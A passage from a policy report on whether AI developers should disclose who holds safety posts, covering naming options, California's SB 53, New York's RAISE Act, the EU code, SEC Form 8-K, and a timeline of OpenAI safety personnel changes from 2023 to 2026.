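| Publish names after a delay | Outside pressure before a decision; some of the harassment around a launch | Notice a vacancy in time, or put questions to the current holder |
| Announce vacancies without naming successors | Harassment and poaching; misreported departures | Check competence or conflicts of interest |
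| Name all the members, but keep their individual views private | The misleading single name; some of the outside pressure | Compare one member's judgement with the results |

OpenAI has tried something like naming only the chair. It gave Agarwal's name to a reporter on the day it published a framework that listed no members of the SAG. In August 2026 it mentioned research leaders for three areas of risk but named only Saachi Jain, the head of safety, to whom they report. This approach gives the public someone to address and protects the privacy of more junior staff. But it makes the scapegoat problem worse, because all the attention falls on one person whose vote may count for no more than anyone else's. It is better suited to a chair who has the authority to make decisions.

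Publishing qualifications and reporting lines is useful even without names. Anthropic does the first of these for its trustees, describing their expertise on the cover of its prospectus without naming them. Critics often care most about reporting lines. The dispute over Chen's reorganisation was about whether safety staff should report to a research executive, and one could follow it without knowing anyone's name. However, the company writes the descriptions, and nobody outside can check them. A precise description also identifies the person, as would happen if Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Officer as "a co-founder who is also chief science officer".

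Delayed publication works well for comparing decisions with their results, because some results are known by the time the names come out. It also prevents anyone from lobbying an officeholder before a decision. But it is nearly useless for detecting vacancies in a company where people change jobs quickly. Scandinaro ran preparedness at OpenAI for about five months. If the company had published each appointment after a year, his name would have appeared in February 2027, roughly half a year after he moved on.

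Announcing vacancies would burden officeholders very little and would have helped in the August dispute. The company would state when a post fell vacant and how the work is being covered in the meantime. A company could avoid declaring a vacancy by calling someone the interim holder. Jain, for example, became interim head of safety systems in July while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. The rule would therefore have to cover stand-ins, as well as posts that the company abolishes. Even then, outsiders could not judge whether the next holder is any good.

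The Future of Life Institute's grading panel shows how a group can name its members and still protect their candour. The institute publishes the names and short biographies of all seven experts, and states that it chose them partly because they had no conflicts of interest. It keeps each expert's grades confidential and publishes only the averages. Readers can check who the experts are, and a company cannot tell which of them gave it an F. A safety committee could similarly publish its members' names and its collective recommendation without recording who voted which way. Its members would still face some risk of harassment, and a member who dissented would have no public proof of it.

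The right combination of these options depends on what power a post carries. The objections to naming someone who can approve or block a release are weak, because that person is likely to be senior and already well known, and cannot be a scapegoat for a decision that was theirs. The objections are stronger for advisers, and naming them is hard to justify unless the company also publishes what they advised. Prompt notice of a vacancy is useful in either case, and the objections to naming people give a company little reason to refuse it.

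## What the law requires developers to reveal about responsible people

No frontier AI law in California, New York or the European Union requires a developer to publish the name of anyone who can approve or block a model. New York's law comes closest, because from 1 January 2027 it will require large developers to give a state office the names of three contacts, though these contacts need not have any say over safety. US securities law requires listed companies to announce when certain people leave, but it identifies those people by corporate title and pay, not by their authority over safety. Two earlier bills would have required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance, but neither of the state laws that replaced them includes this requirement.

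| Law or code | What it requires about individuals | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No names or posts, only a description of governance practices | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Names and details of three contacts | A state office |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Clear responsibilities at every level, but no names | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
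| Form 8-K, Item 5.02 (listed US companies) | Departures of directors and some top officers | The public, within four business days |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Designated senior staff, and a yearly statement signed by a top officer | The Attorney General; the public would have seen a redacted audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first signed | Designated senior staff | State authorities; the public would have seen a redacted copy |

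### California's SB 53

Most of SB 53 applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, lists ten subjects for the framework to cover. They include how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

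A company therefore has to explain how it reviews decisions, but not who reviews them. It doesn't have to name anyone or even create a post. A framework that left every decision to "senior leadership" would describe governance in little detail, but it wouldn't break any explicit rule about people. The report that accompanies each new model must give the public a way to communicate with the company, but a web form would presumably be enough.

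SB 53 can still make a voluntary promise about a post enforceable. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and it may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. If a company's framework under the act included a promise to maintain a safety officer, like the one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, leaving the post empty for months could be a violation. However, only the Attorney General can sue, and would first have to find out about the vacancy. The rule also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, because they can't be fined for lacking a safety officer they never promised.

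Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. The public doesn't see these documents, which the act exempts from the state's public records law because they might contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. Neither document has to identify a decision-maker. An incident report needs only a date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

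The whistleblower rules come closest to dealing with officeholders as individuals. They protect employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which should include most people in designated safety roles. A company can't stop these employees from telling the Attorney General about a violation of the act. For example, a member of a safety committee could report that the committee had been without a chair since spring, if that violated the company's framework. The protected group is roughly the one that a list of safety officeholders would cover, but the act doesn't require anyone to draw up such a list.

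### The duty to designate senior staff

California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It would have required a developer to carry out its safety protocol as written, including by "designating senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". These people would also have monitored and reported on how the company carried out the protocol.

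The bill contained two checks on whether the designation had any effect. From 2026, an outside auditor would have assessed each year how the company designated and empowered its senior personnel. The auditor could therefore have reported that the chief executive was able to ignore the designated officer. The company would have published a redacted version of the audit and given the Attorney General the full one on request. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would also have signed a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General and described how they had verified it. The state would therefore have known at least one name, and that person could not easily have denied involvement in safety later.

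Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he then convened a working group to develop a policy framework for frontier models. SB 53, introduced by the same senator as SB 1047, does not require developers to designate senior personnel, undergo a yearly audit or provide a signed statement.

The New York bill in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) defined a safety protocol as a document that would, among other things, "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". Developers would have had to publish the protocol, including this designation, but could have redacted the public copy to protect employees' privacy. The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could have obtained a version with redactions only where federal law required them.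 If a developer had designated people by name, probably only regulators would have seen the names. A developer could also have designated "the chief compliance officer" without naming anyone, even to regulators.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025, having already agreed with the legislature to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the duty to designate senior staff by repealing the original article and replacing it with one modelled on SB 53. The original was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, which would be 19 March, so the duty seems to have formally applied for about a week.

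In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews links the lighter duties in the final text to the tech industry's lobbying against the bill. That doesn't show that anyone objected to the requirement to designate senior staff. The requirement may simply have disappeared when New York adopted California's wording.

Neither version would have made public who held decision authority. But a duty to designate someone would have made it harder for a developer to leave nobody responsible for compliance, which SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't expressly forbid.

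### New York's three contacts

The amended act requires large developers to publish a framework covering the same ten subjects that California requires. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, another law firm's analysis, calls the two requirements identical. The wording differs slightly, since the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A regulator might use those words to demand a fuller account of who does what, but the words don't explicitly require names.

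Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law is new and has no equivalent in SB 53. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Developers file the statement with a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. It must list the company's business names, its addresses, its main owners, and "the name and contact information" of a first, second and third contact.

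The section requires much more disclosure about owners than about staff. A private developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only those with an interest of 50% or more. Anthropic is an unclear case because its founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no economic rights, and a voting majority alone may not count as an "interest".

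#### Why a contact is not a decision-maker

The first contact's job is to receive inquiries about the act from the office and other government bodies. The section doesn't require contacts to be senior, to understand the models or to have any power over a release. A company could list its general counsel, a compliance manager and someone from government relations, and might be wise to, because they know how to deal with a regulator. The office would then have three accurate names but wouldn't know who approved the company's latest model. It could ask one of the three, but section 1428 requires the contacts only to receive questions, not to answer them.

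#### Whether the office may publish the names

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed statements, but the list may not include "the contact information set forth in paragraph (d)". That paragraph covers "the name and contact information" of each contact. Because it mentions names separately, the ban may apply only to details such as phone numbers and addresses. But "the contact information" could also be shorthand for everything in the paragraph, including names.

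The narrow reading fits the words slightly better, but the broad one is probably closer to the drafters' aim of keeping strangers from calling these people. The difference may be small in practice, because the office is only required to list companies and doesn't have to publish the contacts' names even if it may.

Someone could also request a disclosure statement under New York's freedom of information law. The act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from that law, but not disclosure statements. The office would have to decide whether a general exemption, such as the one for personal privacy, protects the names.

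#### Whether a new contact requires a new filing

A developer must renew its statement every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or when there is "a material change to the information reported". The act doesn't define "material". A new first contact probably qualifies, because the office would otherwise send its questions to the wrong person. A new phone number for the third contact probably doesn't, since the office could still reach the other two. Replacing the second or third contact is a less clear case, which the office could settle with a rule. The section also doesn't set a number of days for filing the new statement, whereas developers have 30 days to publish a material change to their frameworks.

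After notice and a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file a required statement or correct false information. Suppose Tern Labs, the fictional company from earlier, lists its Model Risk Officer as first contact. If she resigned on 3 March and Tern didn't update its statement until 3 September, it could owe $184,000. Even a full year would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

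In the original story, though, she moved to another team at the company. Her name, phone number and email address would remain correct, and she could still receive inquiries. Tern could argue with some force that nothing in its statement had changed, because the statement never gave her job. So even a company that volunteered its safety officer as a contact might not have to report a reassignment.

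The most significant part of the act for people in safety roles may be the office's power to require more information, which it hasn't necessarily decided to use. Statements must contain "all the information required by the office", and another section lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could plausibly use these powers to ask who holds each designated safety role, without a new statute. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the California agency in charge of SB 53 has no comparably broad rulemaking power.

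Federal action could override these state disclosure requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an executive order in which President Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and a White House policy framework that calls for overriding state laws on AI development. The firm considers the New York and California acts likely targets. Both acts also let regulators accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state rule, but only for incident reporting.

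### The European Union's code

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. Developers can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet these duties, and those that don't sign it can do so in other ways. The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* sets out Commitment 8 of the chapter, under which signatories define clear responsibilities for managing systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation", give the people responsible adequate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. The detailed measure separates responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is effective.

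The code is more demanding than SB 53 in one respect. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe governance practices of some kind, but the code requires signatories to decide who is responsible for what, from the board down to working teams, and to fund those responsible. Signatories can still assign responsibility to a committee, a job title or, as in OpenAI's framework, the unnamed directors of its Irish company.

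The code also gives the regulator more information than the public. Signatories notify the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, of their framework. Before putting a model on the market, they send the office a report on its risks and safeguards, which they keep up to date. They publish summaries of both documents only "as necessary". A company could therefore explain its lines of responsibility to the AI Office in detail and leave them out of the public summary. It wouldn't have to name the people responsible in either the documents or the summaries.

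The AI Office can probably get the names of responsible people if it asks for them. The Commission's power to request information from developers was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). After an incident, the office could ask who approved the model. But it might not ask, and Commitment 8 would not require a company to report that its safety post fell vacant in a month without incidents.

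### Departures from listed companies

Companies listed in the United States report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form 8-K, which anyone can read online. Item 5.02 covers changes among directors and senior officers. A company has four business days to report that its chief executive, president, or head of finance, accounting or operations has left the position, or that a director has left the board. When someone resigns, the four days start when they give notice, so the public can learn of a departure before it happens.

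The item also covers "named executive officers", whose pay the company has to disclose individually. At a large company, these are normally the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the three best-paid other executive officers. A safety officer's departure triggers a filing only if the officer also sits on the board, holds one of the specified positions or earns enough to be a named executive officer.

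Anthropic now has to follow these rules. Its registration took effect on 18 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) expected its shares to begin trading on Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic did not tick the boxes on its prospectus cover for smaller and "emerging growth" companies, which may disclose the pay of fewer executives. *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that most of the $18 million was stock.

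Anthropic would have to announce within four business days if Dario Amodei stopped being chief executive, Daniela Amodei stopped being president, or any director left. The chief executive is one of the two people who approve Anthropic's Risk Reports. The other is the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a title the disclosure rule doesn't list. The rule also doesn't cover the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who choose most of Anthropic's board but are neither officers nor directors of the company.

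Jared Kaplan, the last person Anthropic is known to have named as RSO, was also chief science officer at the time. If he still holds both jobs and is among the company's best-paid executives, his resignation from Anthropic would require a filing. Giving up only the RSO role probably wouldn't, because he would keep the executive position that put him in the pay table. Sam McCandlish gave up the role in October 2024 but remained chief technology officer, so Item 5.02 probably would not have required Anthropic to disclose the change even if it had been listed then. A more junior RSO could be appointed and later leave without any filing.

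The rule on successors covers even fewer roles. A company must announce a new chief executive, president or finance chief, but it does not have to announce a new chief science officer, even when it had to report the previous one's departure.

The law also treats directors' and officers' reasons for leaving differently. If a director resigns over a disagreement with the company about its operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows this, the company has to describe the disagreement. When an officer leaves, the company has to disclose only the departure and its date. So if a director and a safety officer both quit over the same model release, the company would have to disclose only the director's reason.

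Google DeepMind's listed parent is Alphabet, so the item covers only people who count as senior officers or directors of Alphabet. Privately held developers don't have to file the form. These gaps follow from the item's purpose, which is to tell investors about changes that could affect the value of their shares. A chief financial officer's exit usually could, while the exit of someone who advises against releasing models might matter a great deal to the public but have little effect on the share price.

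### The case for telling only a regulator

Disclosing names only to a regulator would address most of the objections to naming people publicly. OpenAI, for example, could give a regulator the names of everyone on its Safety Advisory Group without exposing them to harassment, lobbying or rival recruiters.

A regulator with suitable powers can also do more with the names than most outsiders can. It can ask to see the officer's employment contract and check whether their bonus depends on a launch date or whether they report to the head of product. After an accident, it can separately question the officer and any executive who overruled them. That would reduce the risk of the officer being scapegoated, because they could show the regulator their advice even if the company never published it. Financial regulators already use information about responsible individuals, and a later section covers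 how well that has worked.

The added burden would be small, at least in New York, where large developers will already be filing a statement with three names on it. The office could add a line to that statement for each designated safety role, giving the holder's name, start date and supervisor, and require an update within, say, ten business days of a change. In the Tern Labs example, the office would have learned in March that the Model Risk Officer had moved and that a product manager was signing reviews in her place, which the public did not learn until September.

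Protecting individuals' privacy and safety is a better reason to keep their names from the public than protecting public safety. California lawmakers kept incident reports private because the details might endanger public safety, for example by showing an attacker how a safeguard failed, but a name and job title rarely do that. The first version of the RAISE Act recognised the concern for individuals by allowing redactions for employee privacy. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act don't list privacy among their grounds for redaction, perhaps because they don't require names.

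The main weakness of regulator-only disclosure is that the public can't tell whether the regulator is checking the filings. New York's office will publish a list of companies that have filed, but the list would look the same whether its staff called every safety officer to confirm the details or checked nothing. If a post had been empty for a year and the office did nothing about it, the public wouldn't know.

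Secrecy also makes outdated names harder to catch. If a company publishes a name, former colleagues, reporters and rivals can notice when it is out of date. Otherwise, the regulator depends on the company's honesty, whistleblowers and the regulator's own inquiries. Morrison Foerster points out that the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. The Act also gives private citizens no right to sue, so only state authorities can enforce it.

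The annual reports that both states require won't necessarily help. California's first reports are due by 1 January 2027 and will cover safety incidents and whistleblower complaints in anonymised, aggregated form. New York's start a year later and must include similar figures on incidents, plus anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the office could report on vacancies.

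Without publishing any names, a regulator could provide some evidence that it checks. Next to each company on New York's list, the office could state whether each designated safety role was filled, when it last confirmed this with the officeholder, and how many days the role had been vacant that year. Reporters and former employees could then challenge entries they knew were wrong. They would still have to trust the regulator on whether the officeholder was competent or had a conflict of interest.

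## How changes in OpenAI's safety posts became public

OpenAI has changed the people in its safety posts so often since 2023 that its history is the best available test of whether outsiders learn of such changes without a disclosure rule. Outsiders have usually found out within a few weeks, but mostly from reporters or the people who moved. The slowest case with a known date took about two months to become public. This history omits any change that nobody revealed, so the true record is probably worse.

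### Departures in 2023 and 2024

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, left in July 2023 and explained why on LinkedIn. The company publicly treated the post as vacant, telling The Verge that it was seeking "a technically-skilled lead". By December it had abandoned the search and was replacing the division with three teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) credits that news to The Information, a technology news site. Outsiders therefore learned from the press, five months after Willner left, that OpenAI had abolished his post.

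OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, lost both its leaders in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI had announced the team's creation a year earlier, but an anonymous source confirmed that it had been disbanded, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

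OpenAI announced its next safety body, the Safety and Security Committee, in a blog post. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that chief executive Sam Altman would lead it. In September 2024 the company announced that Zico Kolter would chair the committee and that Altman was no longer on it. When Obsolete later asked about Altman's exit, a spokesperson declined to comment.

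In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for human-level AI, announced his resignation. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he would stay until the end of that week, so the public knew before he left. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported that his post on X also said OpenAI was disbanding his team.

Willner, Leike and Brundage could give their own public accounts because they were leaving OpenAI. An employee who is reassigned still works there and may prefer to leave any public explanation to the company.

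### Aleksander Mądry's reassignment

The post of Head of Preparedness has changed hands more visibly than any other at OpenAI. The company's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave the Preparedness team most of the practical work of assessing catastrophic risk. The team ran evaluations, forecast new dangers, managed safety drills and updated a scorecard of how risky the company's models were with and without safeguards. Aleksander Mądry, a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team and was its first head.

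In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry to research on AI reasoning. The Information broke the story and reported that the company had told its staff the week before. Altman confirmed the move on X on a Tuesday. According to CNBC, OpenAI made the decision less than a week before a group of Democratic senators sent Altman a letter, which they did the day before his post. If OpenAI made the change on a working day, it did so between Tuesday and Friday of the previous week, four to seven days before the change became public.

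The senators had asked how OpenAI was meeting its public commitments on safety and wanted answers by 13 August. Because news of the change lagged by a few days, they had no public way of knowing when they wrote that the company had just removed the person in charge of assessing catastrophic risks.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the move would give Mądry a bigger role in the research organisation, and the company told CNBC that he would still work on AI safety. A person who had seen the announcement to staff told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent than the old one.

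It was less clear who now ran the team. Kaur and Biswas of Reuters quoted Altman as saying that executives Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng were taking over "as part of unifying our safety work". The Information had reported that researcher Tejal Patwardhan would manage much of the work. Quiñonero Candela evidently held the title, since he later described himself on LinkedIn as the former Head of Preparedness. Weng left OpenAI that November. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke succeeded her as head of safety systems during 2024.

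### Two changes that came out in April 2025

On 14 April 2025 Quiñonero Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern and had joined a healthcare team three weeks earlier. He wanted to write code again after more than 15 years in management. He had therefore stopped running Preparedness around 24 March. OpenAI is not known to have told the public before his post.

Obsolete saw the post and asked OpenAI about it. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Quiñonero Candela had been closely involved in preparing the next version of the framework and would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity". OpenAI published that version the same day, shortly after Obsolete's enquiry. The timing may be a coincidence, since a document of that length would have been started before the enquiry.

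The enquiry also revealed that OpenAI had recently put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). According to the spokesperson, Sandhini Agarwal had become the group's chair around mid-February. About a week earlier, in a 7 February update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) had presented the SAG as a source of "structured oversight and decision making". The public learned who the chair was only because a reporter asked about somebody else.

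### Was the head's post vacant or abolished?

OpenAI next filled the post of Head of Preparedness in February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Counting from 24 March 2025, the post was vacant for 314 to 341 days, depending on which day in February he started.

For the first nine of those months, OpenAI gave no known public sign that it wanted a new head. On 27 December 2025, Altman posted on X that the company was hiring one. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*, reported that the job paid $555,000 a year plus equity and that Altman warned it would be "stressful". The article, published in a major business magazine, named Mądry as the previous head. It didn't mention Quiñonero Candela, who had held the post after Mądry, although a LinkedIn post had revealed Quiñonero Candela's move eight months earlier.

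It is harder to tell whether the post was vacant during this time or whether OpenAI had abolished it and later created it again. The framework OpenAI published in April 2025 offers some evidence that it had been abolished. The 2023 version had assigned the practical work to the Preparedness team. The new version's appendix on decision-making assigns tasks to the SAG and its chair, the company's leadership, a board committee and a "safety organization leader", but not to a Head of Preparedness. This fits what the spokesperson told Obsolete, which was that preparedness work was now spread across several teams that dealt with capabilities, evaluations and safeguards.

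The appendix can't prove that OpenAI had abolished the post of Head of Preparedness, because Scandinaro later held it while the same version was in force. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates that version 15 April 2025, and OpenAI was still linking to the April update when it published *Path to Astra* in September 2026. A person could evidently hold the post without having any task in the appendix.

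The December listing suggests the post was vacant. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the new head would lead the strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework from within the Safety Systems organisation. OpenAI's listing, *Head of Preparedness*, described a "directly responsible leader" in charge of a "small, high-impact team". So the company wanted someone with the old title to do much of the old job, and some kind of team already existed.

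OpenAI probably eliminated the post in the spring of 2025 and restored it in December. The company said it was looking for a successor when Willner left in 2023, but when Quiñonero Candela moved, it described a new arrangement that did not require one. Nothing public rules out that it was searching for a successor privately.

The formal process for approving models could continue without a head, because the SAG reviewed the evidence regardless. But someone still had to organise the tests. Heidecke is the person most likely to have covered for the missing head, because Stan lists preparedness evaluations among Heidecke's responsibilities as head of safety systems, though OpenAI is not known to have said so.

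The title reappeared in OpenAI's official documents in May 2026, with the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced that document. Scandinaro lost the title about two months later.

### The reorganisation of 2026

Altman announced Scandinaro's appointment on X. As far as the public record shows, that is the only time OpenAI has volunteered the name of a new Head of Preparedness.

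In March 2026 Altman told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and building data centres. The Information reported the message within days. No officeholder had left, but the chief executive, who makes OpenAI's final release decisions unless he delegates them, no longer directly oversaw the people who supplied the evidence for those decisions. The framework's text stayed the same, so outsiders would not have learned of the change from it.

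In July, Heidecke told staff that he was leaving, and WIRED reported his departure the same week, along with a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* dates the WIRED report to Friday 10 July, so the lag was at most four or five days. Chen wrote that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, and that Saachi Jain would report to her as interim head of safety systems. He also gave WIRED a statement defending the reorganisation, so OpenAI had confirmed the main points by the time most people heard of them.

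Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported that OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness. This was correct at the time but stopped being true about three weeks later.

Agarwal's departure got much less attention. She left OpenAI in July, and Axios reported it in one sentence near the end of *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), published on 14 August. Axios wrote that she had "previously led AI safety teams" and didn't mention the SAG. If OpenAI had renewed her term as chair in February, her exit left its main safety committee without a chair; otherwise, someone else had already held the position for months. OpenAI is not known to have named another chair.

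Two other senior people left that summer, neither of them from a designated safety role. Josh Achiam had led a mission alignment team, which OpenAI set up in September 2024 to explain its goals to staff and the public, according to Dataconomy. OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026 and made him chief futurist, and Gizmodo reported his resignation in early July. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on or before 9 July that one of its top safety and policy executives, almost certainly Achiam, would leave on 24 July, which gave the public two weeks' notice. The Financial Times, rather than OpenAI, revealed the exit of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, in August. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* notes that she was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist.

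### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In mid-August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its planned share offering. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, added that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but worried mainly that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

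OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team. In both accounts, the specialists are still at work and different people lead different subjects, and neither mentions a new Head of Preparedness. The accounts differ on whether the specialists still form a team. OpenAI said the team still exists, but then described three research leaders who all report to Jain, who also runs the rest of safety. That arrangement could fairly be called one team or three. To decide, an outsider would need to know whether the three groups still share staff and plans, and whether anyone below Jain combines their findings into one assessment of a model. OpenAI is not known to have published that information.

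The December job listing suggests the change was somewhat smaller than early headlines made it seem. The listing placed the Head of Preparedness inside Safety Systems, so the head of that organisation was presumably above the post from the start. OpenAI may have only removed a layer of management. But the Head of Preparedness was the one person whose whole job was catastrophic risk, while Jain has many other responsibilities.

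Scandinaro no longer has his title, Engadget reported in a correction to its own story, but it is less clear what became of the team. According to a Verge story that Fast Feed reposted, he now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, one of the three subjects he used to oversee. OpenAI is not known to have given the title to anyone else or to have said whether it will. In April 2025 the company described much the same arrangement, with the work divided among teams and no head, and eight months later it advertised the post again.

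The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public database of AI incidents. Its entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), dated 16 August, recorded the disbanding as fact two days before OpenAI's denial appeared. The entry has a label identifying its summary as AI-generated and a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

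### From September to December 2026

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, which none of its models had reached before. The company's Head of Preparedness had moved to other work about a month earlier. OpenAI later shelved the launch of GPT-6.1, a version of Astra.

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at the start of October through an essay in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer works as models grow more capable. He wanted AI companies to adopt the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing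 systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. The public learned who had been leading the transparency work largely because Robinson quit, although he didn't hold a designated safety role, as far as anyone outside knows.

No later change in these posts had come to light by early December 2026, and OpenAI was not known to have named a successor to Scandinaro, Agarwal or Robinson. Jain's position had probably become firmer, since the company called her "our head of safety" in August without the word "interim", though that may have been shorthand. In the more than 20 months since Quiñonero Candela moved to healthcare, Scandinaro was the only person known to have been Head of Preparedness, and he held the post for five or six months.

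### How long the public waited

The table covers the changes that matter most for release decisions. It leaves out Heidecke's 2024 appointment because it is unclear how the public learned of it.

| Change | When it happened | Who revealed it | What OpenAI said | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry moves from Preparedness to research | July 2024 | The Information | Altman confirmed it on X | 4 to 7 days |
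| Kolter becomes chair of the board's safety committee; Altman leaves it | September 2024 | OpenAI | Declined to comment on Altman's exit | Probably short |
| Agarwal becomes SAG chair | About mid-February 2025 | A spokesperson, when Obsolete asked | Governance now sat under the SAG | About 2 months |
| Quiñonero Candela leaves Preparedness | About 24 March 2025 | He did, on LinkedIn | He was "focusing on different areas" | 3 weeks |
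| OpenAI seeks a new Head of Preparedness | December 2025 | Altman, with a job listing | The job would be "stressful" | Unknown, as the search may have begun earlier |
| Scandinaro becomes Head of Preparedness | February 2026 | Altman, on X | He would prepare for severe risks | Probably short |
| Altman gives up direct oversight of safety teams | March 2026 | The Information | Altman told staff he would focus on capital and data centres | Less than a week |
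| Heidecke announces his exit; Glaese and Jain take over | July 2026 | WIRED | Chen defended the reorganisation | At most 4 or 5 days |
| Agarwal leaves OpenAI | July 2026 | Axios, in passing | No known statement | At most 2 to 6 weeks |
| Scandinaro stops being Head of Preparedness | About the end of July 2026 | The Financial Times | Denied disbanding the team | Just over 2 weeks |
| Robinson resigns | By 3 October 2026 | He did, in The Atlantic | Listed its safety measures | Unknown |

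Five of these rows concern people leaving a senior safety post: Mądry, Quiñonero Candela, Heidecke, Agarwal and Scandinaro. Their median lag is about two weeks. Agarwal's lag is an upper limit, because she may have mentioned her departure somewhere before Axios reported it.

News leaked fastest when OpenAI's leaders had told staff about a change. Reporters had the stories about Mądry, Altman's change of duties and Heidecke within about a week. A company with thousands of employees and many reporters watching it can't easily keep a message to staff private. Changes took longer to become public where no message to staff is known, and their disclosure depended on luck. If Quiñonero Candela had not written about his internship, his move and Agarwal's name might have stayed hidden until the job listing in December.

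A rule requiring OpenAI to report each change within ten business days would have made little difference for Mądry or Heidecke. The public would have learned about Quiñonero Candela about a week sooner and about Agarwal's appointment a month or more sooner. The news about Scandinaro would have come only a few days sooner, but the public would have had a dated statement from OpenAI instead of two conflicting accounts.

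The SAG is the gap in the evidence that should most worry supporters of the present system. Every member's term has ended at least once since April 2025, yet as far as is known, no appointment, renewal or departure of an ordinary member has become public in that time. Reporters watch the people who run large teams, so the speed with which changes in those posts become public is not evidence that changes on a committee whose members were already anonymous would come out as quickly.

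### Did OpenAI announce appointments and keep quiet about removals?

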